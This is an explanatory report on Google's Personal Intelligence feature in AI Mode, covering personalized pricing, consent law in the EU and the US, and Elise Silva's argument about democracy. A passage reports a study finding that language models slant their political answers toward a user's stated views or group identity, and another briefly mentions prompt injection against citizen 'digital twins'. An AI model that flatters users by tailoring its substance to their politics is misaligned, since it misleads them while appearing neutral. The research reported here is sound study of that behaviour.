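Individual pricing can raise profit even when the company misjudges some travelers. Suppose it sorts them correctly 80% of the time. It charges 32 of the late travelers $70 and the other eight $45. It also quotes $70 to twelve people who could take the train, and they refuse. The profit is (32 × $45) + (56 × $20) = $2,560, still well above $2,000. In this example, individual pricing raises profit if the company sorts more than about 55% of travelers correctly. The mistakes that make a personal answer unreliable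 wouldn't necessarily discourage a seller from using the same data, because part of the harm falls on the twelve people who lost their ride.

Individual prices can also help people. If most of the travelers were late arrivals, the company might charge everyone $70. A lower personal price would let the others afford a ride. Whether customers gain overall depends on how many would otherwise have gone without a ride. The forty late travelers in this example lose.

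### How a seller could use data it never sees

A seller might learn something about a person from a targeted ad even though Google says advertisers have no access to Gmail. Suppose Google let a ride company aim one ad at people who land late at night and link it to a page where the ride costs $70. The company could infer that anyone who arrived through that link was probably a late traveler, without reading the flight confirmation in their Gmail. Google hasn't announced that advertisers can target groups based on Gmail data, so this is a possible weakness in its assurance, not a known practice.

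In January 2026, Lindsay Owens, who runs the American consumer group Groundwork Collaborative, accused Google of planning to use people's AI conversations to overcharge them. The accusation concerned Google's new shopping tools in AI Mode and the Gemini app. Google called the accusation inaccurate. It said that it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own websites, and that its trial of special offers for shoppers could only lower a price or add a benefit such as free shipping.

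That rule would prevent the crudest form of overcharging, in which AI Mode quotes $70 for a ride that costs $45 on the company's website, but it wouldn't prevent the outcome in the example. The company could list the ride at $70 everywhere and offer a $25 discount to travelers who could take the train. No price on Google would be higher than on the website, and every personal offer would be a reduction, but the forty late travelers would still pay $70. The rule also doesn't address steering, which leaves each price unchanged.

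### State laws and the evidence so far

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In the airport example, the late travelers would see a notice beside the $70 price and know to look elsewhere, but they might not find an alternative at midnight.

Lawmakers in California and Colorado tried to ban the practice with bills that would have restricted the use of personal data to set individual prices, but neither bill became law in 2025. A notice does little for people with few alternatives, so a ban would help them more. But a ban is harder to write, because it has to distinguish overcharging from student discounts and loyalty offers that most customers welcome. Laws that focus on how a business sets a price may also miss steering, which is probably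 the easiest method for a system that recommends products.

For AI Mode, Google's October policy covers personalized "content, including ads". Neither the policy nor the reporting on it describes individual prices based on connected apps, so the concern about prices, unlike the one about ads, is based on what the data would make possible rather than on Google's written terms. Before an expensive purchase, a shopper can guard against both fairly easily by opening the seller's website in a private browser window without signing in, comparing the price, and checking whether AI Mode left out a cheaper model.

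## Whether opting in is an informed choice, and what the law requires

Google answers most objections about training, human review and ads by saying that people choose to connect their apps. After the October change to its privacy policy, it described connecting as entirely opt-in, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*. It is harder to say whether someone who presses "Connect" has agreed to everything Google may then do with their mail and photos.

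The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Roughly, people must know who will use their data and why, be able to accept one use and refuse another, and be able to say no without much disadvantage. Pressing a button is unambiguous enough. The other three conditions are a useful standard even in countries where the GDPR doesn't apply.

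### Do people know what they are agreeing to?

Most people who press "Connect" next to Google Workspace will understand that AI Mode is going to read their email. They are less likely to realize that Maps, Shopping and Translate get the same access, that Google may train its models on a short email in full, or that a reviewer might read it.

Google discloses all this in its help pages. Its page about AI Mode uses the word "consenting" in a note about the access that all Search services receive. But the note is well down the page, which also explains voice search, PDF uploads and how to send feedback. Someone who accepts an invitation to connect while planning a trip has little reason to look for it.

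Silva (2026) argues in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* that policy should address "the gap between opt-in and informed choice". Google could measure that gap cheaply by asking a few thousand connected users whether it may train on text from their email. If most of them said no, the disclosure would have failed, however complete the help pages are. Google hasn't published such a survey.

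Even a careful reader who connected Gmail in the spring couldn't have known about the October exception for ads. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent generally has to ask again before it uses the data for a new purpose, and it can't treat silence as consent.

### One button for many uses

The opt-in is weakest on the requirement that consent be specific. The Alder House traveler can accept the restaurant suggestions but cannot separately refuse training, ads based on mail or access for Shopping.

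Some bundling is reasonable, because few people would want to answer nine questions about nine Search services, and people pay less attention to each question when a company asks more of them. But this hardly justifies combining personal answers with training and ads, since separating them would take only two more switches. Google Photos already lets people refuse human review of their Ask Photos questions and keep using the feature, so Google can evidently offer separate choices.

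### How free the choice is

People who decline lose little at present, since AI Mode still works and they can type in the hotel's name themselves. The main pressure to opt in comes from the invitations. In January, Help Net Security's *Google ties AI Search to Gmail and Photos, raising new privacy questions* described subscribers receiving an invitation to connect, which they could also do from the settings menu. If the invitations keep coming, a subscriber who has declined several times will still be connected after accepting one.

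Help Net Security was more worried about the future. It pointed out that Google had made no commitment to stop at Gmail and Photos, and asked "how much real choice users will have" once people expect search to work this way. Google could reduce that choice without removing the switch, for instance by designing new features mainly for connected accounts and putting less work into answers for everyone else. Silva adds that features launched as experiments tend to become defaults, and that unhappy users have few comparable alternatives because Google has roughly 90% of the global search market.

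The first part of that worry has proved right. The list of apps grew from two to four in ten months, and Drive and the Gemini app are due to follow. But connecting is still off by default, and Google hasn't made it a condition of using AI Mode, so Help Net Security's larger concern remains a plausible prediction.

Google's defenders can also argue that the feature is useful and the choice reversible. It is useful, particularly for people who struggle to find things in a crowded mailbox, though critics sometimes write as if nobody could sensibly want it. The argument about reversibility is weaker, because disconnecting Gmail leaves the saved answers and any training copies in place. The GDPR also requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. It is doubtful that Google meets this requirement, since users press one button to connect but must go through two menus to disconnect and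 delete the history.

### People who never chose

Ana, the sister who booked Alder House in the earlier example, isn't told if AI Mode uses an email she sent, and she has no setting that can prevent it. Even if she has never used Google, the only way she can keep what she writes out of Search is not to email people who have connected their Gmail.

People who don't connect their own Gmail may still find it hard to keep emails they send out of AI Mode's reach, because recipients may have connected theirs. If a host emails a party invitation to 20 guests, and each guest independently has a one in ten chance of having connected a mailbox, the chance that the invitation reaches at least one connected mailbox is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only one person in fifty has connected, the chance is still 33%. The host's own decision not to connect doesn't change either figure. Both shares are hypothetical,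 because Google hasn't published the real one. Reaching a connected mailbox also only makes the email available, and AI Mode still has to retrieve it for an answer.

Photos and calendars raise the same problem. A friend at the edge of a holiday picture may not know the picture exists. A calendar entry can list every guest at a meeting and the reason for it, which is sensitive if the meeting is a support group. In the Gemini app, Google also uses photos to create new images. On its page *Personal Intelligence*, it invited American users in September to put "you and your loved ones into new scenes and artistic styles" from Google Photos without uploading anything. The page mentions no way for those loved ones to refuse.

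Under the GDPR, the traveler can't consent for Ana. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, so the traveler may keep Ana's email and show it to a friend, but that exemption doesn't cover Google. To use Ana's personal data for its own purposes, Google would need another legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its interests against hers.

Google could argue that showing the traveler a hotel address from Ana's email affects Ana very little, and I think that would be right if it weren't for training. Training is harder to justify because it benefits Google without helping Ana or answering the traveler's question.

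### What European law requires

The GDPR also requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, what people would expect, how the new use could affect them and how sensitive the data is. Using a booking email to find restaurants near the hotel is closer to the traveler's reason for keeping it than using it to train a model or choose ads.

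Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects has stronger protection. A company generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to use it, and legitimate interests aren't enough. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that information can count as sensitive even when it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A request for a ground-floor room after a knee operation could well qualify. Google's promise not to base personalized ads on health wouldn't be enough to satisfy this rule, because it also covers reading the data, summarizing it and training on it.

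Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from combining personal data from a designated "core platform service" with data from their other services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has given consent that meets the GDPR's standard. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. Frequent invitations to connect Gmail after a refusal would therefore be a problem in the EU.

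The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Google Search, Maps and Shopping each as a designated service. Gmail and Google Photos aren't listed, but Article 5(2) still applies when Google combines their data with data from Search. A single permission that gives Search, Maps and Shopping access to Gmail looks hard to reconcile with a "specific choice".

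The DMA doesn't ban a feature like Personal Intelligence. Google already uses account settings and consent banners to ask European users whether they want to link its services. It described these in *Complying with the Digital Markets Act* when the rules took effect in March 2024, and warned at the time that recommendations across different products would no longer work the same way. A European version of Personal Intelligence could probably comply if it had separate permissions, fewer reminders and, for those who refuse, the ordinary AI Mode that already exists.

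In September 2025 the French data protection regulator fined Google €325 million over ads inserted between Gmail messages and cookies placed without valid consent, according to *French SA*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. The case concerned where Google showed ads and how it got permission for cookies, so it doesn't settle whether AI Mode may read mail.

The other case is closer to Personal Intelligence, which depends on the successor to the Web & App Activity setting. On 21 September 2026, Ireland's regulator fined Google €403 million over location data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018*. The regulator found, among other things, that Web & App Activity had breached the rules on lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and that Google had kept the data too long. However, the decision covers only May 2018 to February 2020,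 and Google responded that it had since changed the policies involved.

European law may also loosen. A draft from the Council, where EU governments negotiate legislation, would let companies use legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. According to Rijo, it drops the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), accuses the draft's supporters of putting AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. If the draft became law, it could make training on Ana's email easier to defend, but wouldn't by itself remove the DMA's consent rule.

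### Can Europeans connect their apps?

AI Mode is widely available in Europe. Google's June list includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland and every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except France. Availability is different for the connections to Gmail and Photos.

Android Authority reported that the April rollout in the Gemini app left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In September, Google still explicitly excluded all three, along with Nigeria. Germany got a more limited feature called "Remembered Information", which heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* describes as a kind of precursor.

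The evidence for AI Mode supports the same conclusion but is less complete. On 26 November, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Google verknüpft AI Mode mit Wallet und Drive* that Germany wasn't on the list of countries for the connections. That fits the earlier case of the paid account in Poland that had no option to connect.

Google's figures fit a wider exclusion. Its June list for AI Mode has about 230 countries and territories. Removing the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria leaves roughly 200, close to the "nearly 200" Google announced for Personal Intelligence in May. This doesn't prove that Google removed exactly those countries, but people in Europe can reasonably assume that the connections are unavailable unless the buttons appear in their account.

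Google gives no reason on its page about the Gemini app. It also gave none when it withheld its agent, Gemini Spark, from the same four markets in July, according to TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026). European law is an obvious possible explanation, but the DMA can't be the whole explanation because it doesn't apply in the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. All three have general data protection laws, but so does South Korea, where Google offers the connections. Google may want to avoid the cost of building a separate version while the rules are changing.

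Some places where the feature is available rely more on a right to refuse. Under Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act, for example, a company that uses personal data for marketing must stop when the person objects (*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*). Whether this rule covers an ad shaped by a summary of someone's email is untested.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal health privacy rules bind doctors, insurers and their contractors, so they offer little protection for a clinic reminder in a personal Gmail account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and some states go further. California lets residents limit certain uses of sensitive data, which includes the contents of email unless the company was the intended recipient. That may help a Californian who objects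 to ads or training, but the law makes exceptions for providing a service the person has requested.

The FTC's 2011 order against Google grew out of a dispute very like the present one. In 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail and used people's email contacts to set it up. The FTC alleged that Google had broken a promise to ask before using information for a new purpose. Google settled, and the order runs for 20 years. It forbids Google to misrepresent its privacy practices and requires a privacy program with independent audits every two years.

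The order also requires express consent before Google shares users' information with third parties in new ways. Moving data from Gmail to Search doesn't trigger that clause, because both belong to Google. But the ban on misrepresentation also covers Google's own use of data. If Google told users that it didn't base ads on certain data and then did, the FTC could seek penalties, as it did in 2012 when Google paid $22.5 million over misleading statements to users of Apple's Safari browser. The October policy makes such a case harder because it discloses the new use. People who connected earlier have a better argument, since FTC staff warned in 2024 that quietly loosening privacy terms retroactively could be unfair or deceptive.

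**The Gmail scanning lawsuits.** In 2013 Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss claims that Google had illegally intercepted email to choose ads and build profiles. She wasn't persuaded that Google's terms had clearly told users about this, or that people who wrote to Gmail users had agreed to it by sending an email. A year later, she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because people had learned about the scanning in different ways and a court would have to examine their consent individually. A later case on behalf of people without Gmail accounts ended in a 2018 settlement that restricted scanning for ads but paid those people nothing.

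No final ruling in these cases found scanning illegal, and the cases apply only partly to AI Mode. They relied on wiretapping laws, which mainly cover messages in transit, whereas AI Mode searches mail that has already arrived. Federal law also generally accepts the consent of one party to a conversation, and the account holder has consented. California requires everyone's consent, so a sender like Ana would have a somewhat better chance there, but she would still have to show that searching stored mail counts as interception.

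In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found in *Rodriguez v. Google* that Google had invaded the privacy of people who had turned off the Web & App Activity setting. Google had kept collecting data about their use of other companies' apps through Firebase, a set of tools for app developers. A post on the forum belfry.rip puts the award at $425 million and the number of users at 98 million. According to the post, the judge, Richard Seeborg, had noted internal messages suggesting that Google was "intentionally vague" because a clearer account might alarm users.

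The verdict doesn't make Personal Intelligence unlawful, because it concerned data that Google collected after people had said no, and this feature works only for people who opt in. A jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts. The verdict would matter more if Google kept drawing new details from Gmail after someone disconnected it. Jurors might then ask, as they did in *Rodriguez*, what an ordinary person would expect the switch to do.

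Illinois gives unusual protection to people who appear in photos. Its biometric privacy law requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, whether or not that person is a customer. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims over face grouping in Google Photos, and Illinois residents who appeared only in other people's pictures could claim a share. The settlement didn't decide whether Google had broken the law, and the law wouldn't cover most other things AI Mode might infer from a picture, such as where someone was on holiday.

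### Complaints since October 2026

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* found no public response to the October change from data protection authorities or advocacy groups by 1 November. This may be partly because the rollout excluded Europe, where regulators and campaigners have brought many of the major cases against Google but have few local users of this feature to protect. Any case could also be slow. The Irish fine came seven years and ten months after the original complaints, and at that pace a complaint about the October policy would be decided in 2034.

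## Elise Silva's argument that personalized AI search may threaten democracy

Elise Silva argues that if Google answers each person differently, people may have less information in common, and democratic debate may suffer. Most other objections to Personal Intelligence concern the people who connect their apps or the people who write to them, but hers would remain even if every user had given fully informed consent.

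Silva made this argument on 8 June 2026 in Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. She directs policy research at the University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security. According to Pitt Cyber's *Elise Silva PhD, MLIS*, she used to be an academic librarian and oversaw an information literacy curriculum, which taught students to find and judge sources. Her argument reflects that background in its attention to citing and checking.

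Silva's article responds to *A new era for AI Search*, Google's announcement of 19 May. In that announcement, Google opened Personal Intelligence to nearly 200 countries and territories, redesigned the search box and introduced information agents, which monitor the web in the background and send the user written updates. Silva distinguishes possible harms to individuals, who may lose privacy or fail to recognize an ad, from possible harms to communities, which may lose knowledge their members share. The loss of shared knowledge could affect even someone who has never connected an app. She thinks regulators have long asked whether Google harms its competitors and should also ask how its designs affect the public.

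### The argument in six steps

Silva doesn't number her premises, but the argument about communities runs roughly like this:

1. Google handles most of the world's searches, so its design choices affect how most people find information.
2. Two people who ask the same question can now get substantially different answers, because AI Mode draws on their personal data.
3. These answers are fleeting, hard to recreate and hard to cite, so other people can't easily check them.
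4. Search used to supply some common ground, because the same query brought most people broadly similar results.
5. Democratic debate needs enough common ground for people who disagree to argue about the same things.
6. Deeper personalization may therefore weaken democratic debate.

Silva's argument is tentative. She gives no measurements of how much AI Mode's answers differ or of any effect on public debate, and she phrases several of her points as questions. The headline's claim of a threat to democracy is stronger than the claims in the text.

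### One company and trillions of searches

Silva puts Google's share of the global search market at about 90% and the number of searches at more than five trillion a year, so even a rare effect could change many answers. If one search in a thousand concerned politics, and personal data changed the substance of one in a hundred of those answers, 50 million answers would be altered each year. Both rates are invented, however, and with billions of users, the average would be far less than one altered answer per user a year.

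Google's dominance also complicates the argument. A single search engine that gives everyone the same results provides more common ground than five competing engines would, so reducing Google's market share might solve other problems but leave people with less in common. Silva could reply that this is why Google's choices matter so much, since people who depend on one company for common ground have the most to lose when it stops providing it.

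### How many people get a different answer

Silva notes that AI Mode has a billion monthly users and that Google often puts people into it by default. But connecting apps is optional, so her argument depends on how many users have connected them, a smaller number that Google hasn't published.

Common ground exists between people, so it makes sense to count pairs of users as well as individuals. If one user in five had connected an app, 36% of randomly chosen pairs (1 − 0.8²) would include at least one connected person. A minority of users can therefore affect a larger share of conversations, if their data changes the answers they talk about.

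The number is also likely to grow. In early November, Google began showing a pop-up in AI Mode that reads "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence" and has a button to continue. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*, found this "a bit extreme", though the pop-up tells people they can change the setting at any time.

Some personalization doesn't depend on connecting apps. When Google began testing AI answers in 2023, it tailored them only to details such as the person's location and previous query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Results Are Not Really Personalized* (2023). AI Mode now draws on past searches, and someone planning a trip should be able to pick up where they left off in a new conversation, according to Newsroom America. Silva is therefore right that search is becoming more personalized,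 although the figure of a billion overstates how far Personal Intelligence has spread.

### Coats, ice cream and ballot measures

Google's launch examples for AI Mode concern coats, sneakers, family outings and the title of a movie about the user's life. Giving two people different coat recommendations doesn't threaten democracy. Venkatachary explains that the system is also meant to answer general questions without personal data, and "How does the Senate work?" should count as a general question.

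Silva's concern is more serious for questions that are both personal and political. If a homeowner asks how a school tax on the ballot would affect them, AI Mode could use the property tax bill in their Gmail to answer. A parent who asks the same question might get an answer about class sizes. Both answers could be accurate and useful, but the two voters would learn about different effects of the same measure.

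A mailbox may also reveal which party someone supports. Jain and colleagues found that models' political explanations moved toward a user's views when the models could infer those views. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models short news items containing evidence for both sides of a political question, then added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, including two of the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

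A user's stated opinions and group labels could each shift a model's stance. A model easily swayed by stated opinions wasn't necessarily easily swayed by group labels, and the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The models had instructions not to mention the user's group, so a reader would have had no obvious sign of why a response was slanted.

The experiment supports Silva's claim about what could happen, but it differed from AI Mode. The researchers supplied the political label, which AI Mode would have to infer from email. They also asked for an opinion, whereas people who search usually want information. The 13 models tested included Google's open model Gemma, but not Gemini.

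### Random differences and sorted ones

Answers vary even without personal data, for reasons ranging from location to chance. Google says that clicking a result and then going back can also bring up related results. Search results have varied between people for years, which suggests that a difference between two people's answers does not by itself harm democracy.

But it matters who gets which answer. Suppose there are eight good arguments about rent control, four for and four against, and each AI answer has room for four. Suppose also that there are two towns, and half the residents of each are tenants. In one town, AI Mode picks four arguments at random for each answer. In the other, tenants always get the four in favor and landlords the four against.

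| | Arguments two tenants share | Arguments a tenant and a landlord share | Average for a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2 on average | 2 on average | 2 |
| Selection by personal data | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The average is the same in both towns. In the first, a tenant and a landlord can expect to have two arguments in common, and each can tell the other about two more. In the second, they have none in common, and each probably thinks the other has read nothing sensible on the subject.

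Personal data can lead a search engine to show different arguments to different groups, whereas random variation in results spreads those arguments across the population. Silva doesn't make this distinction, but it is a reply to the objection that search results have always varied. Variation by location falls somewhere in between, because neighborhoods often lean one way politically.

### Citing an answer that nobody else can see

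A citation credits a source and lets other people check it. Silva worries that AI answers are "difficult to recreate, and even harder to cite", and that this could weaken habits that journalism, science and public debate depend on.

The order of results on the old search page also changed over time, but people didn't mind because they cited the pages it led to. AI Mode links to web pages too, so if a neighbor claims that a ballot measure would double the property tax, a voter can still ask for the link and read the county's estimate.

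However, an AI answer makes claims of its own, which a results page did not. It includes some points, leaves out others and often reaches a conclusion, and none of the linked pages is responsible for that combination. In *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (2025), Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey describe this as a change from a visible marketplace of links to a single verdict. They add that people have no ready way to correct a flawed answer, such as one about the rules of a public park.

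Silva had described an earlier stage of the problem in a conversation with Hendrix (2024) in *AI and Epistemic Risk*. She used the term "container collapse" to describe how books, blog posts and news reports look much alike on a screen, so readers lose clues about how much to trust each one. An AI answer removes more of those clues by blending the sources into one text.

Personal data makes answers even harder to check. If part of an answer comes from the user's email, other people can't open the source, and they shouldn't be able to. The Gmail and Photos icons help the person who asked, and the "Personalization" icon Google has promised will too, but none of them help people who hear the answer secondhand. A screenshot of the answer doesn't show which private details shaped it.

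Most of Silva's complaint about citation would apply without Personal Intelligence, because even an unpersonalized answer may change from one day to the next. It is therefore the part of her argument that depends least on how many people connect their apps.

### Did search ever supply common ground?

Google has long supported Silva's description of how search worked in the past. In 2018, its spokesperson Danny Sullivan called it a "myth" that personalization gives people very different results for the same query, Search Engine Land reported.

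Those shared results also seem to have been informative. Good Authority describes experiments in which researchers asked people to look up a ballot measure, in one case by approaching them with a laptop on the streets of Atlanta. People who used Google knew a lot more about the measure than people who didn't. They mostly clicked on top-ranked sites, which tended to be mainstream.

But people got the same results only if they typed the same words. According to a CITAP podcast on filter bubbles, the keywords people choose already carry bias. Someone who looks up "rent control failures" will see different pages from someone who looks up "rent control benefits", even with personalization off. AI Mode probably widens this gap because its queries are about three times as long, and few people will write the same long question. The situation Silva describes, in which two people ask the same thing,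 is therefore becoming rarer for reasons that have little to do with Gmail.

Silva's argument is supported by the fact that a list of results could tolerate differences in wording better than a single answer can. Singhal (2011) defended personalization on Google's search blog partly by saying that Google promotes variety and almost always provides "a list of search results, rather than just one". Two people who asked different questions could still notice some of the same pages. AI Mode keeps the links, but its main product is one answer, so this defense no longer fits very well.

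Search is also only one source of common ground, and perhaps not the main one. *Common Core in Danger?* (2021) describes a study in which 356 people in Germany kept a diary for two weeks in 2016, naming each day's two most important political issues and where they had learned about them. Relying on social media made people's lists neither more nor less compatible, while relying on news media made them more compatible among the politically more extreme. The study is ten years old and wasn't about AI search, but it suggests that a society with strong news organizations could cope with quite varied search answers.

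That finding can also support Silva's argument, because AI search may weaken news organizations. Pattison and colleagues mention reports that clicks through to websites have fallen by as much as 55% in three years. Google disputes such reports and says that overall clicks are stable. If the reports are right, AI search could reduce common ground by taking readers away from newspapers, even if it gave every user the same answer.

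### How much common ground does democracy need?

The concern is much older than AI Mode. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a diverse democracy needs shared experiences. Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for what personalization might create. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Sunstein's phrase "social glue" and Pariser's "a unique universe of information for each of us". It also explains how a bubble could form without any intent to manipulate. A search engine could learn which sites attract similar readers and show conservatives mostly conservative sites, narrowing their view while they believe the results are neutral.

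The same work notes that other scholars are skeptical, and finds it unclear how much people should worry. Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia who is among the best-known skeptics, argued in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019) that the concept is vague, that the evidence for it is weak, and that it distracts from the harder question of why people who see opposing views reject them. If he is right, giving everyone the same AI answer about rent control wouldn't bring tenants and landlords much closer to agreement.

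Silva's fifth premise can withstand this criticism because it requires only that people have enough in common "to at least argue about the same things", not that they agree. Even so, AI Mode seems less dangerous in this respect than a social media feed, which suggests topics, because it mostly answers questions about topics the user has already chosen. Information agents are closer to a feed because they select which developments to report, but the user still sets the subject. Google planned to offer them first to paying subscribers.

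Silva also refers to research on "habitual adaptation to personalized content". She doesn't name the research in the text, but the wording closely matches *Habitual generation of filter bubbles* (Kaluža, 2022). Kaluža argues that the main problem is that content adapts to people and people get used to content that suits them, with each process reinforcing the other, rather than isolation from other views. Kaluža (2023) calls the focus on measuring the diversity of information a wrong starting point and contrasts personalization with the ideal of a public sphere that doesn't adapt to anyone.

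The argument from habit gives Silva an answer to Bruns, because evidence that people still see varied content wouldn't refute it. But it also makes her claim harder to test. Researchers could test it by following users of personalized answers for a year to see whether they become less willing to read a news report or an answer written for a general audience. If they didn't, the argument would be much weaker.

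### Silva's opposite worry in 2024

Two years earlier, when Google launched AI Overviews, Silva had nearly the opposite concern. In *AI-Powered Search and the Rise of Google's "Concierge Wikipedia"* (2024), she warned that people would get a "machine-determined consensus" of many results, in a neutral tone that discouraged them from looking further. She feared that minority perspectives would disappear. Pattison and colleagues likewise expect AI answers to favor majority views.

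The problems of everyone getting the same answer and everyone getting a different one can occur together, as they do in the second rent control town. Each resident sees only one side, in a confident tone that makes it look complete, and the two groups see different sides. A good answer for public debate would include plenty of variety and give everyone much of the same content.

In 2024, Silva told Hendrix that she was partly "intuiting" how search habits would change and was looking forward to longer studies. She acknowledged that fears like hers echo older anxieties about technology, and that "we're okay still".

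### Fears and hopes for personal AI in public debate

Schneier and Sanders, in *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, fill a gap in Silva's argument by describing how politicians might respond. AI could give each person their own version of the news. Candidates would then gain more from making many small promises, such as a tax cut for one group and a park for another, than from giving a speech on general policy. Each voter might hear the promise meant for them and never learn the total cost of all the promises.

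They also see benefits, such as AI that could cover local news in places that no longer have reporters. They think the companies' incentives matter more than the technology's capabilities, which suggests asking how Google earns money from personalized answers as well as how it writes them.

Other writers want personal AI to play a larger part in politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins", models that learn a citizen's political preferences and could help the person weigh far more policy proposals than anyone has time to read. The thesis also examines the risk of prompt injection, since someone who used hidden text to influence these assistants might also influence the debate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also presents a hopeful view, but notes that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings. It favors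 AI that supports discussion over AI that makes decisions.

Personalized help could make debate more equal. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that public deliberation tends to favor people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. An assistant that explained what a zoning proposal would mean for a reader's street could bring in someone who would otherwise stay silent.

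Personalization can change how an answer explains a subject or change the substance of the answer. Google's example of explaining physics through tennis changes only the explanation, so people who are given different examples can still discuss gravity with each other. An answer that leaves out arguments the reader would dislike changes the substance. The distinction isn't always clear, because choosing the most relevant example also means choosing what to leave out.

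### What could be done

In her 2026 article, Silva calls for more attention to how Google makes design choices and who has a say in them. She doesn't propose a detailed remedy for lost common ground, though her premises suggest several.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A shared, unpersonalized answer to civic questions | People who ask the same question could start from the same text | One company would write that text for everyone |
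| Limits on how personal data shapes political answers | Personal details could help with explanation without filtering arguments | Google would have to decide which questions are political |
| Permanent links to answers | Other people could read, cite and challenge the exact wording | Two people could still get different answers |
| Access for researchers | The public could learn how far answers differ, and for whom | Nothing would change until someone acted on the findings |

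The most direct remedy would be to show everyone the same answer. "Try without personalization" only partly does this, because each user has to ask for it and the model may still word the answer differently each time. For an election or a ballot measure, Google could show everyone in a district the same dated text, with the personalized version below it. But this would raise Silva's 2024 concern again, because any slant or mistake in the text would reach all the voters at once. Including the main opposing arguments, with links to their sources, would reduce that risk.

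Limiting how personal data shapes political answers would give Google less power over a common text. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalized models but concedes that they could erode shared reality. It proposes "bounded personalization" with explicit requirements for diversity. In the rent control example, such a rule might require every answer to include at least two arguments from each side, so tenants and landlords would know some of each other's case. *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values* (2025) suggests alternative spaces for public discussion that are open to everyone, which would help whatever Google decides.

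Silva's recommendations in 2024 included giving researchers access and teaching students to search critically with AI tools. Pattison and colleagues give a good precedent for such access in COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists who obtained its outputs found racial bias that the courts had missed. Real AI Mode answers would expose people's mail, so researchers would do better to use invented mailboxes. Google could also publish totals, such as the share of political questions for which it used personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to get data from very large search engines, but the Gmail and Photos connections don't seem to be available in the EU.

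Permanent links currently have the strongest case because they would be useful even if Silva is wrong about personalization. Wikipedia lets readers link to an old version of an article and see what has changed since. A link to an AI answer could similarly preserve its text, date, model and web sources. Google would have to remove personal details first, or someone sharing an answer about rent control might reveal how much rent they pay.

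## Measuring how far personalized answers differ from person to person

Silva's argument depends on how much two people's answers to the same question differ because of their personal data, which she doesn't measure. Pariser illustrated the filter bubble with two screenshots from 2011, which showed that two friends got very different results when they searched Google for "Egypt" (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, *What did you see?*, 2018). Screenshots like these don't show why the results differ. The friends may have lived in different cities, searched at different times or reached different Google data centers.

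### Separating personalization from chance

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, describes a method for dealing with this problem. Researchers create accounts that match in everything except the feature they want to test, such as age or search history. All the accounts send the same question at the same moment from the same place. One account also has a twin with an identical setup. Any difference between the twins' results must be due to chance. For example, Google may be testing a new ranking on some users, or one data center may have a newer copy of the web index.

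Suppose a tenant and a landlord in the same city ask AI Mode whether rent control would help, and the same question is entered from a duplicate of the tenant's account. Each answer cites eight sources. Researchers can measure the overlap between two answers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources the answers share divided by the number of distinct sources across both.

| Pair of answers | Shared sources | Different sources in total | Overlap |
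|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and twin | 6 | 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Tenant and landlord | 4 | 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The tenant and the landlord have an overlap of 0.33, which is 0.67 short of a perfect overlap of 1. The twins have an overlap of 0.60, which is 0.40 short even though there are no personal differences between them. Only the gap between the two overlaps, 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27, can therefore be attributed to personalization.

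That gap could still be due to chance if it comes from a single question. Suppose the gap typically varies by about 0.20 from one question to the next. Averaging it over 100 independent questions reduces the uncertainty to about 0.20/√100 = 0.02, so an average gap of 0.27 would be far too large to explain by chance.

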